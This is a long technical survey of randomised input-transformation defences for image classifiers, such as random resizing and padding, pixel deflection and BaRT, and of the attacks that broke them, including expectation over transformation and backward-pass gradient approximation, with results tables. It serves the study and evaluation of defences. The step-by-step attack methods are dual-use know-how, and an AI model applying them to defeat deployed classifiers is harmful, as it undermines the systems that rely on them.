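An attack has probably become stuck if an iterative attack fails to beat a single-step one, if an attacker who has the model fails to beat one who does not, or if the success rate stays below 100% even with no limit on the perturbation. In Xie's 21-pattern test, the most damaging attack on Inception-v3 was the single-step one at 10/255. The comparison is not quite fair, because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model and may have used a smaller one.

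The re-test covered nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All were said to withstand a white-box attacker, but none had been proven to. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly.

### Averaging over random transformations

The re-test used expectation over transformation to deal with random transformations. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) originally developed this method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial objects that would fool a classifier from any angle. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

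The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the average loss over random transformations t:

maximise E over t of loss(h(t(x + δ)))

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling:

1. Draw a few random transformations, say 30.
2. Apply each to the current adversarial image, run the results through the network and compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the original pixels.
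3. Average the gradients, take a small step in that direction and pull the perturbation back within the limit.
4. Draw new transformations and repeat.

A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose an image has three pixels, the attacker can raise or lower each by one unit, and the defender picks one of three views at random. In every view, the correct class starts with a lead of 2 over the wrong one. The table shows how this lead changes when the attacker raises a pixel by one unit, and the lead that remains after two attacks.

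| View | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Lead after attacking A only | Lead after attacking the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −3 | +1 | 5 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |

An attacker who considers only view A raises pixels 1 and 3 and lowers pixel 2. This fools the classifier on A, but it is still right on B and C, so a majority vote would be right too. Raising any pixel, however, lowers the lead by 1 on average over the three views, so an attacker who follows the average raises all three pixels and fools the classifier on every view.

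The averaged attack is less effective on A than the attack made for A alone, so random views can make the attacker's task harder. If every lead had started at 4, no combination of one-unit changes would have fooled the classifier on all three views, and the attacker would have needed changes of more than 1.33 units. Athalye and colleagues also found in practice that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

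But the increase can be manageable. Researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each to make the classifier choose a randomly selected wrong class, and tested every altered image under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier chose the attacker's class 96.4% of the time and the correct one 0.9% of the time. These transformations vary continuously, so there are far more of them than the 12,528 patterns.

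### When a step has no useful gradient

Averaging does not help with rounding, because every sample has the same useless gradient. Guo's bit-depth reduction to eight levels, for example, rounds pixel values of 0.48 and 0.49 to the same level, 0.43. Such a small change in the input doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. Yet a perturbation of 8/255, or 0.031, is enough to raise 0.48 to 0.51, which rounds to the next level, 0.57.

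The solution in the re-test was the backward-pass differentiable approximation. Computing a gradient takes two passes through the system. The forward pass computes the output, and the backward pass works out how each input value contributed to it. The attacker runs the real transformation g on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces g with a similar function that has a usable gradient. A defender wants g(x) to look like x, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged:

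gradient of h(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of h at the point g(x)

In the rounding example, the attacker now gets the gradient for a pixel at 0.43 and applies it to the true value of 0.48. The estimate is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps, but the errors tend to even out. The attacker still has to use the real transformation in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the replacement in both the forward and backward passes against other defences, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

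If a transformation is both random and hard to differentiate, the attacker can combine the two methods by averaging several approximate gradients. *Stochastic Security* (2020) calls this combination the strongest known attack on defences that process the input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applies it to a defence that resembles total variance minimisation, averaging over 40 random sets of dropped pixels. The paper suggests approximating only the gradient of the reconstruction, because the gradient of dropping pixels can be computed exactly.

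### The accuracy left to each defence

Expectation over transformation reduced the accuracy of Xie's defence on Inception-v3 to 0.0%, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The lowest accuracy in the original tests of that network was 32.8%. The attack was targeted and succeeded on every image, even though it counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image on all ten random draws. The re-test did not include the contest entry, which used an adversarially trained network.

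Accuracy with Guo's defences also fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time. Averaging alone defeated cropping. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression required the backward-pass approximation, while total variance minimisation and quilting required both averaging and the approximation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each transformation separately and argued that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part. Guo and colleagues told them that quilting might resist attacks better if the attacker did not know exactly how it worked.

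The perturbation size is uncertain in the attack on Guo's defences, though not in the attack on Xie's. The paper's text gives a typical change of 0.05 per pixel value, but its summary table gives 0.005. The smaller number matches the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues tested. The larger one, about 13/255, would exceed even the roughly 8/255 at which cropping had kept 41% to 50% accuracy.

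The re-testers reproduced the original results before running their own attacks. According to their conference slides, they also showed their findings to the defences' authors. They published their code, which later researchers used to repeat the attacks.

### Why 12,528 patterns were not enough

An attacker needs only the average gradient over the random patterns, and can estimate it from a sample. The precision of the estimate depends on the sample size and how much the gradients vary between patterns, and hardly at all on the total number of patterns. Thirty random patterns therefore estimate the average about as well whether there are 12,528 patterns or 12 million. Xie and colleagues assumed that an attacker would have to defeat the patterns one by one, which would take 12,528 gradients for each step of the attack and 12.5 million for 1,000 steps.

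In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, showed how small the sample can be. The 2018 attack on Xie's defence had used 1,000 steps with 30 patterns each, or 30,000 gradients. They repeated it as an untargeted attack with 200 steps and a single random pattern per step, and it still succeeded on every image. Such an attack sees at most 200 patterns, or 1.6% of the total. Against Guo's cropping, 1,000 steps with one random crop each succeeded on 99.0% of images. Each step adds to the same perturbation, so the attack averages over the patterns as it goes along. (The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives the smallest size in Xie's defence as 200 pixels instead of 299. If this is not a misprint, the attack saw an even smaller share of the patterns.)

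Sampling would not help, however, if the patterns had nothing in common. The average gradient would then be close to zero, and no small perturbation would work on most patterns. A linear approximation makes this precise. Suppose every pattern's gradient has the same length and every pair of gradients has correlation ρ. With a fixed Euclidean limit, a perturbation along the average of n gradients has this share of the effect, on each of those patterns, that a perturbation made for it alone would have:

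√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The expression under the root is the same as the one for the error that remains after averaging correlated views. For unrelated patterns (ρ = 0) and n = 12,528, the share is under 1%, so the attacker would need a perturbation about 112 times as large. With a correlation of only 0.1, the share is 32%, and a perturbation about three times as large is enough. At that correlation, adding more patterns makes almost no difference.

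By the same approximation, the effect on a pattern that the attacker has never seen is ρ/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) after sampling m patterns. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, sampling one pattern gives 32% of the effect of using all 12,528, sampling 20 gives 83%, and sampling 200 gives 98%. The value of 0.1 is an illustrative assumption, but the patterns must be related to some extent, or the attacks would have failed. Every pattern shows the same photograph to the same network, and many differ only by a shift of one pixel.

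Xie's own experiments gave evidence that an attack on some patterns can carry over to others. The 21 fixed patterns make up less than 0.2% of the total, yet attacking them reduced accuracy on freshly drawn patterns from 97.4% to 62.9% under Carlini-Wagner. In another test, the defence had only four possible positions, one pixel apart, and the attacker used three of them while the defender used the fourth. Inception-v3 classified 70.2% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly, so the attack carried over on nearly 30%.

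Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say the 21-pattern attack had limited success because it used the same patterns at every step, so the perturbation overfitted to those patterns. Drawing new patterns at each step avoids this. The number of patterns drawn per step seems to matter less. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), which tested other randomised defences on small images, reports no significant gain from averaging more than ten gradients per step.

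### Resizing and padding as part of an attack

The idea also works for attackers who have no access to the defended system. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used their own defence as part of an attack. At each step, with a set probability, the attack randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient. It uses one random pattern per step instead of averaging over several. This is meant to keep the perturbation from fitting one network too closely, so that it works on others.

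They tested the attack on the leading contest defences, computing perturbations on eight public networks. The method that had won the contest's attack tracks succeeded on 45.7% of images against their own second-placed entry. Adding random resizing and padding to that method raised its success rate to 69.8%. The entry used one of the eight networks, so the attacker lacked only the random transformations. The third-placed defence used different transformations, including JPEG compression, rotation and zooming, but the success rate against it also rose, from 46.6% to 64.4%. Perturbations that tolerate one kind of shift and rescaling apparently tolerate others.

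Random resizing and padding has since become a standard part of attacks computed on substitute models. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that it makes these attacks less effective when the substitute is itself robust to adversarial images, mostly because of the resizing.

### What protection remains

The defence remains more useful against attackers who can only send images to the system and observe its answers. Such an attacker estimates the gradient from small differences between answers, or searches for the decision boundary by trial and error. Random resizing and padding makes the answers fluctuate, so the estimates become unreliable. In the ImageNet tests by Dong and colleagues, Xie's defence and another randomised one kept higher accuracy against most such attacks than the other methods, including networks trained on adversarial images. But Dong and colleagues suggest that researchers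 could develop more powerful query attacks that evade random defences.

Gao and colleagues identify a more basic conflict between protection and clean accuracy when the attacker has the model. If a network gives the same answer for every pattern, the transformation has no effect on either clean or adversarial images. They illustrate the conflict with inputs that are single numbers. One class has a mean of −1 and the other a mean of +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses the sign to choose between them. The attacker can move the number by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

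| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random number added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Adjusted classifier with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which counts only inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. By that measure, the random number helps, adjusting the classifier to it removes part of the gain, and a majority vote removes the rest. The last column is the product of the first two and gives the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right both before and after the attack. It is 50% in every row, so in this example the random number protects no additional inputs and only makes the classifier wrong on more inputs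 before the attack.

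## Why a vote over distorted copies gets clean images wrong

In that one-dimensional example, a vote over many draws restored all the clean accuracy that the adjusted classifier had lost. With real images, voting often restores only part of the lost accuracy. Kou and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2020) investigated why, using pixel deflection, a defence that an experimenter can strengthen one pixel at a time.

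### Pixel deflection

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, replace a few random pixels with nearby ones and then smooth the image:

1. Pick a random pixel.
2. Look it up on a map, scaled from 0 to 1, of where the network detects objects. Skip the pixel with a probability equal to the map's value there.
3. Otherwise, overwrite it with a random pixel from a small square around it.
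4. Repeat these steps, 100 times in the standard setting.
5. Remove noise from the result.

The map depends on the predicted class, which is probably wrong on an attacked image. Prakash and colleagues therefore average the maps of the five most likely classes, giving each half the weight of the one before. The map directs the distortion towards the background, on the reasoning that attacks spread their changes over the whole picture while classifiers rely on the object. But in Luo's experiments the part of the perturbation on the object did most of the harm, and the map tends to leave that part in place. Adding the map made little difference to the recovery rate, raising it from 73.5% to 74.6% against fast gradient sign and lowering it slightly against DeepFool.

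The last step splits the image into wavelets, which are patterns of different sizes and positions, and reduces the strength of each. The weakest patterns, which are most likely to be noise, disappear. With a vote over ten runs, this step raised clean accuracy from 97.4% to 98.9%.

The table shows how the number of deflections affects a single run of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The clean images are ones the network already classifies correctly.

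| Deflections | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 100% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 79.7% | 93.1% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| 10,000 | 80.3% | 69.1% | 69.7% |

As the number of deflections rises to 100, the defence recovers more adversarial images but loses a little accuracy on clean ones. Beyond 100, accuracy falls on both clean and adversarial images. A hundred deflections change only about 0.1% of the pixels, so the perturbations they undo must have been fragile. When Prakash and colleagues more than doubled the size of the fast gradient sign perturbation, accuracy in a single run fell from 79.9% to 61.5%.

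None of these attackers knew about the defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018) did, and in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* they attacked pixel deflection with the backward-pass approximation, reducing its accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with perturbations of at most 4/255. Targeted attacks succeeded on 97% of images, where success meant that the classifier assigned the attacker's class nine times out of ten.

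### A hundred copies of one digit

Kou and colleagues applied pixel deflection to MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They made 100 randomly deflected copies of each digit, ran them through a small network called LeNet-5 and recorded each copy's ten class probabilities. For each class, they then drew a smoothed curve showing how often each probability occurred. A majority vote ignores most of this information because it counts only the most probable class for each copy.

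The test used clean digits that the network had classified correctly and digits that it had misclassified after a fast gradient sign attack. For the digit 8, the vote was right on 78% of the clean images and recovered 24% of the attacked ones. The clean 8s it got wrong tended to be classified as 2s or 3s, as did the attacked 8s. Clean 6s were misclassified as 4s or 5s, as were some of the attacked 6s.

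The overlap suggests that many wrong votes on attacked images come from the deflection, after it has broken up the perturbation. But the perturbation still had an effect, or the recovery rate would have been closer to 78%. An attack may also push a digit towards the classes it most resembles, which are probably the same ones that random damage makes it look like.

Errors on ordinary photographs can be just as systematic. When Shanmugam and colleagues averaged one ImageNet network's predictions over crops, flips and enlargements, a little over a third of the label changes replaced a correct label with a wrong one. The crops favoured small or off-centre objects, so the label on one photograph changed from "palace" to "dome". Adding more copies of the same kind would not correct such an error.

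### How far apart the classes remain

Kou and colleagues compared two images' curves by measuring the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them and averaging it over the ten classes. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two distributions and draws a value from the chosen one. The divergence measures how much information the value gives, on average, about the toss. It is zero if the distributions are identical and largest if they don't overlap.

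Without deflection, clean images of the same digit have very similar curves, while attacked images of that digit have widely different ones because the network assigns them to various wrong classes. With more deflections, the clean curves become more varied, the attacked curves become more alike, and the two groups move closer together. The distance between the curves of different digits also shrinks, but at 300 deflections it is still larger than the distance among clean images of the same digit, so the curves contain information about the class even where the vote is wrong.

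At 800 deflections, all the distances converge and the information is lost. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels. If every pixel is equally likely to be picked, 300 deflections overwrite about 32% of them, and 800 overwrite about 64%.

### A case where the spread identifies the class

A made-up example with two classes, 5 and 6, shows what a vote can miss. For each image, the network assigns these probabilities to "6" on ten deflected copies, and the rest to "5".

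| Image | Probability of "6" | Votes for "6" | Average for "6" | Copies above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 6 | 0.9 on four copies, 0.1 on six | 4 | 0.42 | 4 |
| Clean 5 | 0.54 on four copies, 0.34 on six | 4 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Attacked 6 | 0.9 on three copies, 0.1 on seven | 3 | 0.34 | 3 |

Voting and averaging both select "5" for all three images. The clean 6 and the clean 5 have the same number of votes and the same average. They differ in spread because some copies of the 6 look unmistakably like a 6, while the 5 is ambiguous on every copy. A program that had seen many clean examples could learn that a few probabilities above 0.8 indicate a 6. It would then classify the attacked 6 correctly too, without having seen an attacked image.

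Kou and colleagues built such a program, which they call a distribution classifier. It takes the curves for an image and returns a class. They trained it on curves from 1,000 clean digits and left the original network unchanged. For the classifier, they tried a random forest (a collection of decision trees), an ordinary small neural network, and a distribution regression network, in which each node holds a whole distribution instead of a single number.

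### Gains over voting

The classifiers were tested with pixel deflection, random resizing and padding, and random pixel noise, each against four attacks. On MNIST, the distribution regression network was on average 1.7 points more accurate than voting on clean images and 5.9 points more accurate on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the average gains were 6.4 points on clean images and 3.6 points on attacked ones.

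Most of the gain on clean images came from cases where voting had done badly. These are the CIFAR-10 results with pixel deflection:

| Settings chosen for | Clean, vote | Clean, classifier | Attacked, vote | Attacked, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 75.9% | 84.1% | 36.4% | 39.0% |
| Iterated fast gradient sign | 75.7% | 83.1% | 51.7% | 58.2% |
| DeepFool | 93.5% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 92.3% |
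| Carlini-Wagner | 92.5% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 90.8% |

Undefended clean accuracy is set at 100%. In the first two rows, the classifier recovers about a third of the clean images that voting loses, but the defence still lowers clean accuracy by 16 or 17 points.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the distribution regression network sometimes did worse than voting. With pixel deflection tuned for the fast gradient sign attack, the network scored 59.5% on clean images, compared with 61.7% for the vote and 71.8% for the random forest. The forest also sometimes did worse than voting, but only against DeepFool, where voting was already accurate.

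Kou and colleagues did not compare their classifier with a plain average of the probabilities, so some of the gain might come from using the probabilities at all. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found averaging better than voting for another defence based on random transformations.

### The effect of more copies

On clean digits, both voting and the distribution classifier became more accurate with more copies, but voting soon levelled off while the classifier kept improving. Once there are enough copies to establish which class wins most often, further copies rarely change the vote, but they still make the curves more precise. On attacked digits, the number of copies hardly affected the accuracy of either method.

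In ImageNet tests by Prakash and colleagues, voting also recovered only part of the loss. A single run of pixel deflection lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.7 points, and a vote over ten runs lowered it by 1.1. The vote helped much more against the Carlini-Wagner attack, raising accuracy from 92.7% to 98.0%.

A 2026 study of medical images without any attacks shows how large the remaining loss can be. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, trained four types of model on each of three sets of 28×28-pixel images and then tested them on up to 100 randomly altered copies per image. The copies combined flips, slight rotations, crops, colour changes and blur. Averaging over 50 copies lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases. A ResNet-18 classified 87.0% of bowel-tissue images correctly without alteration. Replacing the original with one altered copy cost about 43 points, and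 averaging over 50 copies still cost 31.6. (The paper's abstract says that the loss grows with more copies, but its detailed results show this partial recovery.)

Medeiros attributes much of the remaining loss of accuracy to batch normalisation, in which the convolutional networks rescale their internal signals using averages from training. Those averages came from unaltered images and did not fit the altered ones. Averaging and weighting by confidence gave similar accuracy to voting.

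Including the original image among the copies considerably reduced the loss of accuracy when there was only one altered copy, in one case from 37.0 points to 8.6. When there were ten or more altered copies, they outweighed the original. Including the original helps less as a defence, because the original copy of an attacked image contains the whole perturbation.

### Settings that favoured recovery

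Kou and colleagues chose the strength of each transformation to recover as many attacked images as possible, regardless of the effect on clean ones. This probably makes voting less accurate on clean images than it would be at a strength chosen to balance accuracy on clean and attacked images, and leaves the classifier more errors to correct.

They also chose a different setting for each attack. On MNIST they used 300 deflections against fast gradient sign, 100 against its iterated version and 10 against DeepFool. The classifier never trains on attacked images, which they present as an advantage because a defender doesn't know the attack in advance. But without knowing the attack, a defender couldn't choose the best number of deflections either. Prakash and colleagues used one setting against every attack.

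Clean accuracy depended heavily on the settings for resizing and padding. On CIFAR-10, the version used against iterated fast gradient sign shrank each image from 32 pixels to between 19 and 25 before padding it, which left 35% to 61% of its area. With voting, clean accuracy was 79.8%. The version used against DeepFool resized images to between 28 and 32 pixels and scored 97.6%. Xie's milder ImageNet version, which only enlarged images, lost at most 2.7 points.

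For one setting on CIFAR-100, Kou and colleagues also report how many of the network's original errors each method corrected, so accuracy on all clean images can be calculated. The undefended network classifies 78.9% of them correctly. With resizing and padding, voting still gets 65.7% of those images right and corrects 12.3% of the network's errors, for about 54% accuracy overall. The random forest gets 79.5% right and corrects 18.1% of the errors, for about 67%. The forest recovers about half of the accuracy lost by voting, but requires 50 passes through the network per image, or 100 on MNIST.

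### Later tests and informed attackers

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) rebuilt the defence with random resizing and padding, and their independent tests confirmed the gain on clean images. On all CIFAR-10 test images, clean accuracy was 92.8% without a defence, about 71% with resizing and padding alone, and about 83% with the distribution classifier added.

They did not find a comparable gain under attack. Their attacker could not see inside the system, but had all or half of its training images and could ask it to label them. The attacker trained a substitute network on those labels and computed perturbations on the substitute. With all the training images, the strongest attack left accuracy at 25.9% without the defence and 24.9% with it. With half the images, accuracy was 42.6% without the defence and 30.9% with it.

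In another test, the attacker could not query the system, and the undefended network was 92.3% accurate under an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack. The defence lowered accuracy by 10.4 points, close to the drop it causes on clean images. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the lack of protection to the convolutional layers, which are the same with and without the defence.

Kou's own test against an attacker who could only query the system had given more favourable results. It used the boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it step by step towards the original, checking the system's output each time. Within 5,000 steps, the attack reached much smaller perturbations on the undefended network than on the voting system, and the distribution classifier was even harder to attack. But Mahmood and colleagues excluded such attacks from their study because even slight randomness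 can defeat them.

Kou and colleagues did not test an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. They thought expectation over transformation would be very slow, since each answer takes 50 to 100 passes, and they found it unclear how to combine it with an attack on a random forest. Gao's later experiments weaken the argument about speed, because one random pattern per step was enough to defeat resizing and padding.

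Such an attacker may not need to target the distribution classifier separately. In the example above, the classifier recognises the attacked 6 because three copies still have a high probability of "6". A stronger perturbation that lowers that probability to 0.1 on every copy would remove this evidence, and the curves could then match those of a clean 5. The targeted attacks on pixel deflection came close to this on ImageNet, where the successful images were assigned the attacker's class in nine runs out of ten.

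A random forest does not prevent such attacks either. Cohen and Giryes (2021), in *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest*, built a similar defence, but trained the forest on copies of both clean and attacked images. To test it against an attacker with full knowledge, they trained a six-layer neural network to imitate the forest and computed gradients through this network. They report excellent results against informed attackers when they combined the forest with a network trained on adversarial images, so the forest alone may not explain these results.

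## Combining many random transformations

The attacks of 2018 could average over random crops, or over random resizing and padding, because the random versions of an image were so similar. A defender might therefore mix transformations that do very different things to the image. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) tried this on ImageNet in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They hoped that a random combination of transformations would be a strong defence, though they accepted that each was weak by itself.

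### Up to ten transformations in random order

The defence, BaRT for short, draws on 25 transformations in ten groups. Mahmood and colleagues list JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, changes to the image's frequencies, zooming, colour changes, histogram equalisation (a contrast adjustment), greyscale mixing and denoising. The remaining group reduces the number of colour levels. To make one view, the defender takes these steps:

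1. Choose up to ten transformations at random.
2. Choose a random strength for each. The swirl, for example, has a radius of 10 to 200 pixels, and the colour reduction leaves 8 to 200 levels.
3. Apply them one after another in random order.
4. Classify the result with a network trained on images transformed in the same way.

The system then takes a majority vote over several views of the image. Raff and his co-authors set the strengths of the transformations by eye, adjusting them on ten training images so that they could still reliably tell what each picture showed.

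If the defender draws k of n transformations, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences as n!/(n − k)!. A later reconstruction of BaRT drew ten out of 26, which allows about 19 trillion sequences, not counting the random strength of each transformation. But as with resizing and padding, the attacker doesn't have to try them all.

Raff and colleagues report that BaRT achieves up to 24 times the accuracy of previous work under attack. Sitawarin (2022), in *Demystify Random Transform Defenses*, gives the accuracies as 36% for BaRT and 1.5% for a network trained on adversarial images. The factor is large mainly because the earlier accuracy was so low, and BaRT still misclassified nearly two-thirds of the attacked images. NVIDIA, whose processors ran the experiments, puts BaRT's top-5 accuracy under attack at 57.1%. With ten transformations, targeted attacks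 never succeeded.

The attack in these tests took the defence into account. It used 40 steps of projected gradient descent and averaged over 40 random draws at each step. Because some of the transformations have no useful gradient, the experimenters also used the backward-pass approximation. They trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and computed the gradient through that network, instead of passing the gradient back unchanged.

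They believed that BaRT worked because no single perturbation could succeed under so many combinations. As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of successive steps, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Its average size was 0.37 with one transformation and 0.016 with ten. With ten, each gradient was therefore almost perpendicular to the last, so the attack kept changing direction.

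But very noisy estimates of a steady direction would look the same. Suppose each estimate has a similarity of 0.126 with the true average gradient, and the errors are unrelated. Two estimates then have a similarity of 0.126², or about 0.016. The sum of 40 such estimates has a similarity of 0.63 with the true gradient, and the sum of 1,000 has a similarity of 0.97. If so, a perturbation that works may well exist, but the attacker needs more steps or better estimates to find it.

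### Poor imitations

Chawin Sitawarin, Zachary Golan-Strieb and David Wagner tested this in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. BaRT's inventors helped with the details but could not release their code, so the three rebuilt the defence. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and allowed perturbations of up to 16/255. One version of the defence drew ten transformations from 26 and had a clean accuracy of 88.1%. The other drew only from the 21 that are differentiable, whose gradients an attacker can compute exactly, and had a clean accuracy of 87.4%. Every attack used 40 steps, and only the method of computing the gradient changed.

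| Gradient of the transformations | Accuracy, all 26 | Accuracy, differentiable only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating networks for most of them | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Passed back unchanged | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

Better gradients alone halved BaRT's accuracy. Even the crude method of passing the gradient back through the transformations unchanged lowered accuracy more than using models trained to imitate them.

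Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. In the imitating networks, each output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away. Cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image can move its contents much further, so the networks cannot reproduce the crop. The networks had also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack most received images that other transformations had already altered. Finally, the gradient has to pass back through ten transformations in a row, so one bad imitation can spoil the whole estimate.

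The 25.2% is not directly comparable with the original 36%, because choosing among ten classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. Comparisons within the table are still valid, and its first row uses the method that produced the original 36%.

### A less noisy attack

BaRT might also have used poorly chosen transformations, so the same researchers tried to build the best defence of this type. They took 33 transformations, replaced any non-differentiable step with a smooth equivalent, and used an automated search to find the transformation strengths that gave the highest accuracy under attack. The defence averaged the class probabilities over 20 views.

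On Imagenette, this defence classified 89.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.4% for an ordinary network. A standard attack with expectation over transformation reduced accuracy only to 70.8%. A new attack reduced it to 6.3%, mostly by making the gradient estimates vary less:

- **Loss.** The standard attack computes a loss for each view and averages the losses. With the usual loss, a view on which the correct class has a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, and one on which it has 0.05 gets 0.95. The attack therefore spends most of its effort on views that it has already fooled. The new attack first averages the raw class scores over the views and then compares the correct class with the strongest wrong one, which gives every view the same weight.
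- **Order.** All the views within a step use the same transformations in the same order, and only the strengths vary. This change alone lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%.
- **Network shortcuts.** The attack gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which bypass some of its layers. Researchers had already found that this helps perturbations carry over from one network to another.
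- **Momentum.** Each step combines the current gradient with those of earlier steps, so the noise partly cancels. With the new loss and the shortcuts but no momentum, accuracy was still 51%.

The new attack took more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for testing defences, left accuracy at 85.5%. It usually stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image once, and with a random defence, that error may be due to chance.

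The table compares the defence with standard adversarial training and a later variant called TRADES. The perturbation limit was 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
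| Standard adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |

On CIFAR-10, random transformations lowered clean accuracy by 14 points, about as much as adversarial training did, and protected fewer images. On Imagenette, TRADES had nearly the same clean accuracy as the random defence and was five times as accurate under attack. Adding adversarial training to the random defence hardly helped there. The researchers attribute this to the attack they used in training, which had only 50 steps because 1,000 would have taken too much computing power.

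### When averaging is unnecessary

Gao and colleagues asked how random a defence has to be before an attacker needs expectation over transformation. Besides cropping, resizing and padding, they attacked three other defences with one random draw per step. Two of these change the network's internal signals, and the third uses random noise to detect attacks. The attacks succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images.

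Rotating the image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees did little to stop attacks, even though it seems highly unpredictable. With 50 gradient computations and a perturbation limit of 8/255, untargeted attacks succeeded on every ImageNet photograph and targeted attacks on 99.0%. These rates were the same whether the attack took ten steps with five angles each or 50 steps with one.

Averaging over several random draws within each step did help against heavier randomness. When the defence added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 (half the full range) to every pixel value, a targeted attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8% of images. With 100 steps and ten draws per step, it succeeded on 40.3%.

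An ordinary attack may fail against a random defence only because it took too few steps, or steps that were too large. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes from its re-tests that defences without a principled use of randomness "rarely benefit from its addition".

### Robustness against invariance

Making the transformations stronger leads to another difficulty, which Gao and colleagues consider more fundamental. They call a model invariant to a transformation if it gives the same answer with and without it. Their argument runs as follows:

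1. A random transformation can rescue an attacked image only if it changes the model's answer.
2. A model whose answers change easily under the transformation also misclassifies many clean images.
3. To recover clean accuracy, the defender retrains the model on transformed images, which teaches it to ignore the transformation.
4. If the model ignores the transformation completely, an attack on the undefended model also works on the defended one.

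In their single-number example, described earlier, the defender adjusts the classifier by moving the threshold between the classes from 0 to 1. The table also shows how often the defended classifier agrees with the undefended one, calculated from their definition of invariance.

| Defended classifier | Same answer as without the defence | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|
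| Threshold at 0 | 75% | 70.4% |
| Threshold at 1 | 82% | 65.8% |
| Threshold at 1, vote over many draws | 100% | 59.4% |

Gao and colleagues prove that as the threshold moves from 0 to 1, agreement always rises and robustness always falls. Majority voting takes both changes to their limit, because the random numbers cancel out and leave the original classifier. The proof covers only this example, so experiments are needed to show whether the same holds for images.

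They tested BaRT on Imagenette with up to six transformations and a vote over 500 views. Before retraining, the transformations lowered clean accuracy and many attacks failed. After retraining, clean accuracy was above 90%, compared with 96.9% for the undefended network, and attacks succeeded on nearly every image. The attack used 200 steps without averaging, much less effort than in the re-test by Sitawarin and colleagues, but it also faced fewer transformations. Most of the protection disappeared early in retraining, before clean accuracy had fully recovered, so a defender could not keep both the protection and the accuracy by stopping partway.

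On CIFAR-10, the defence was random noise and the attack was targeted:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy before retraining | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
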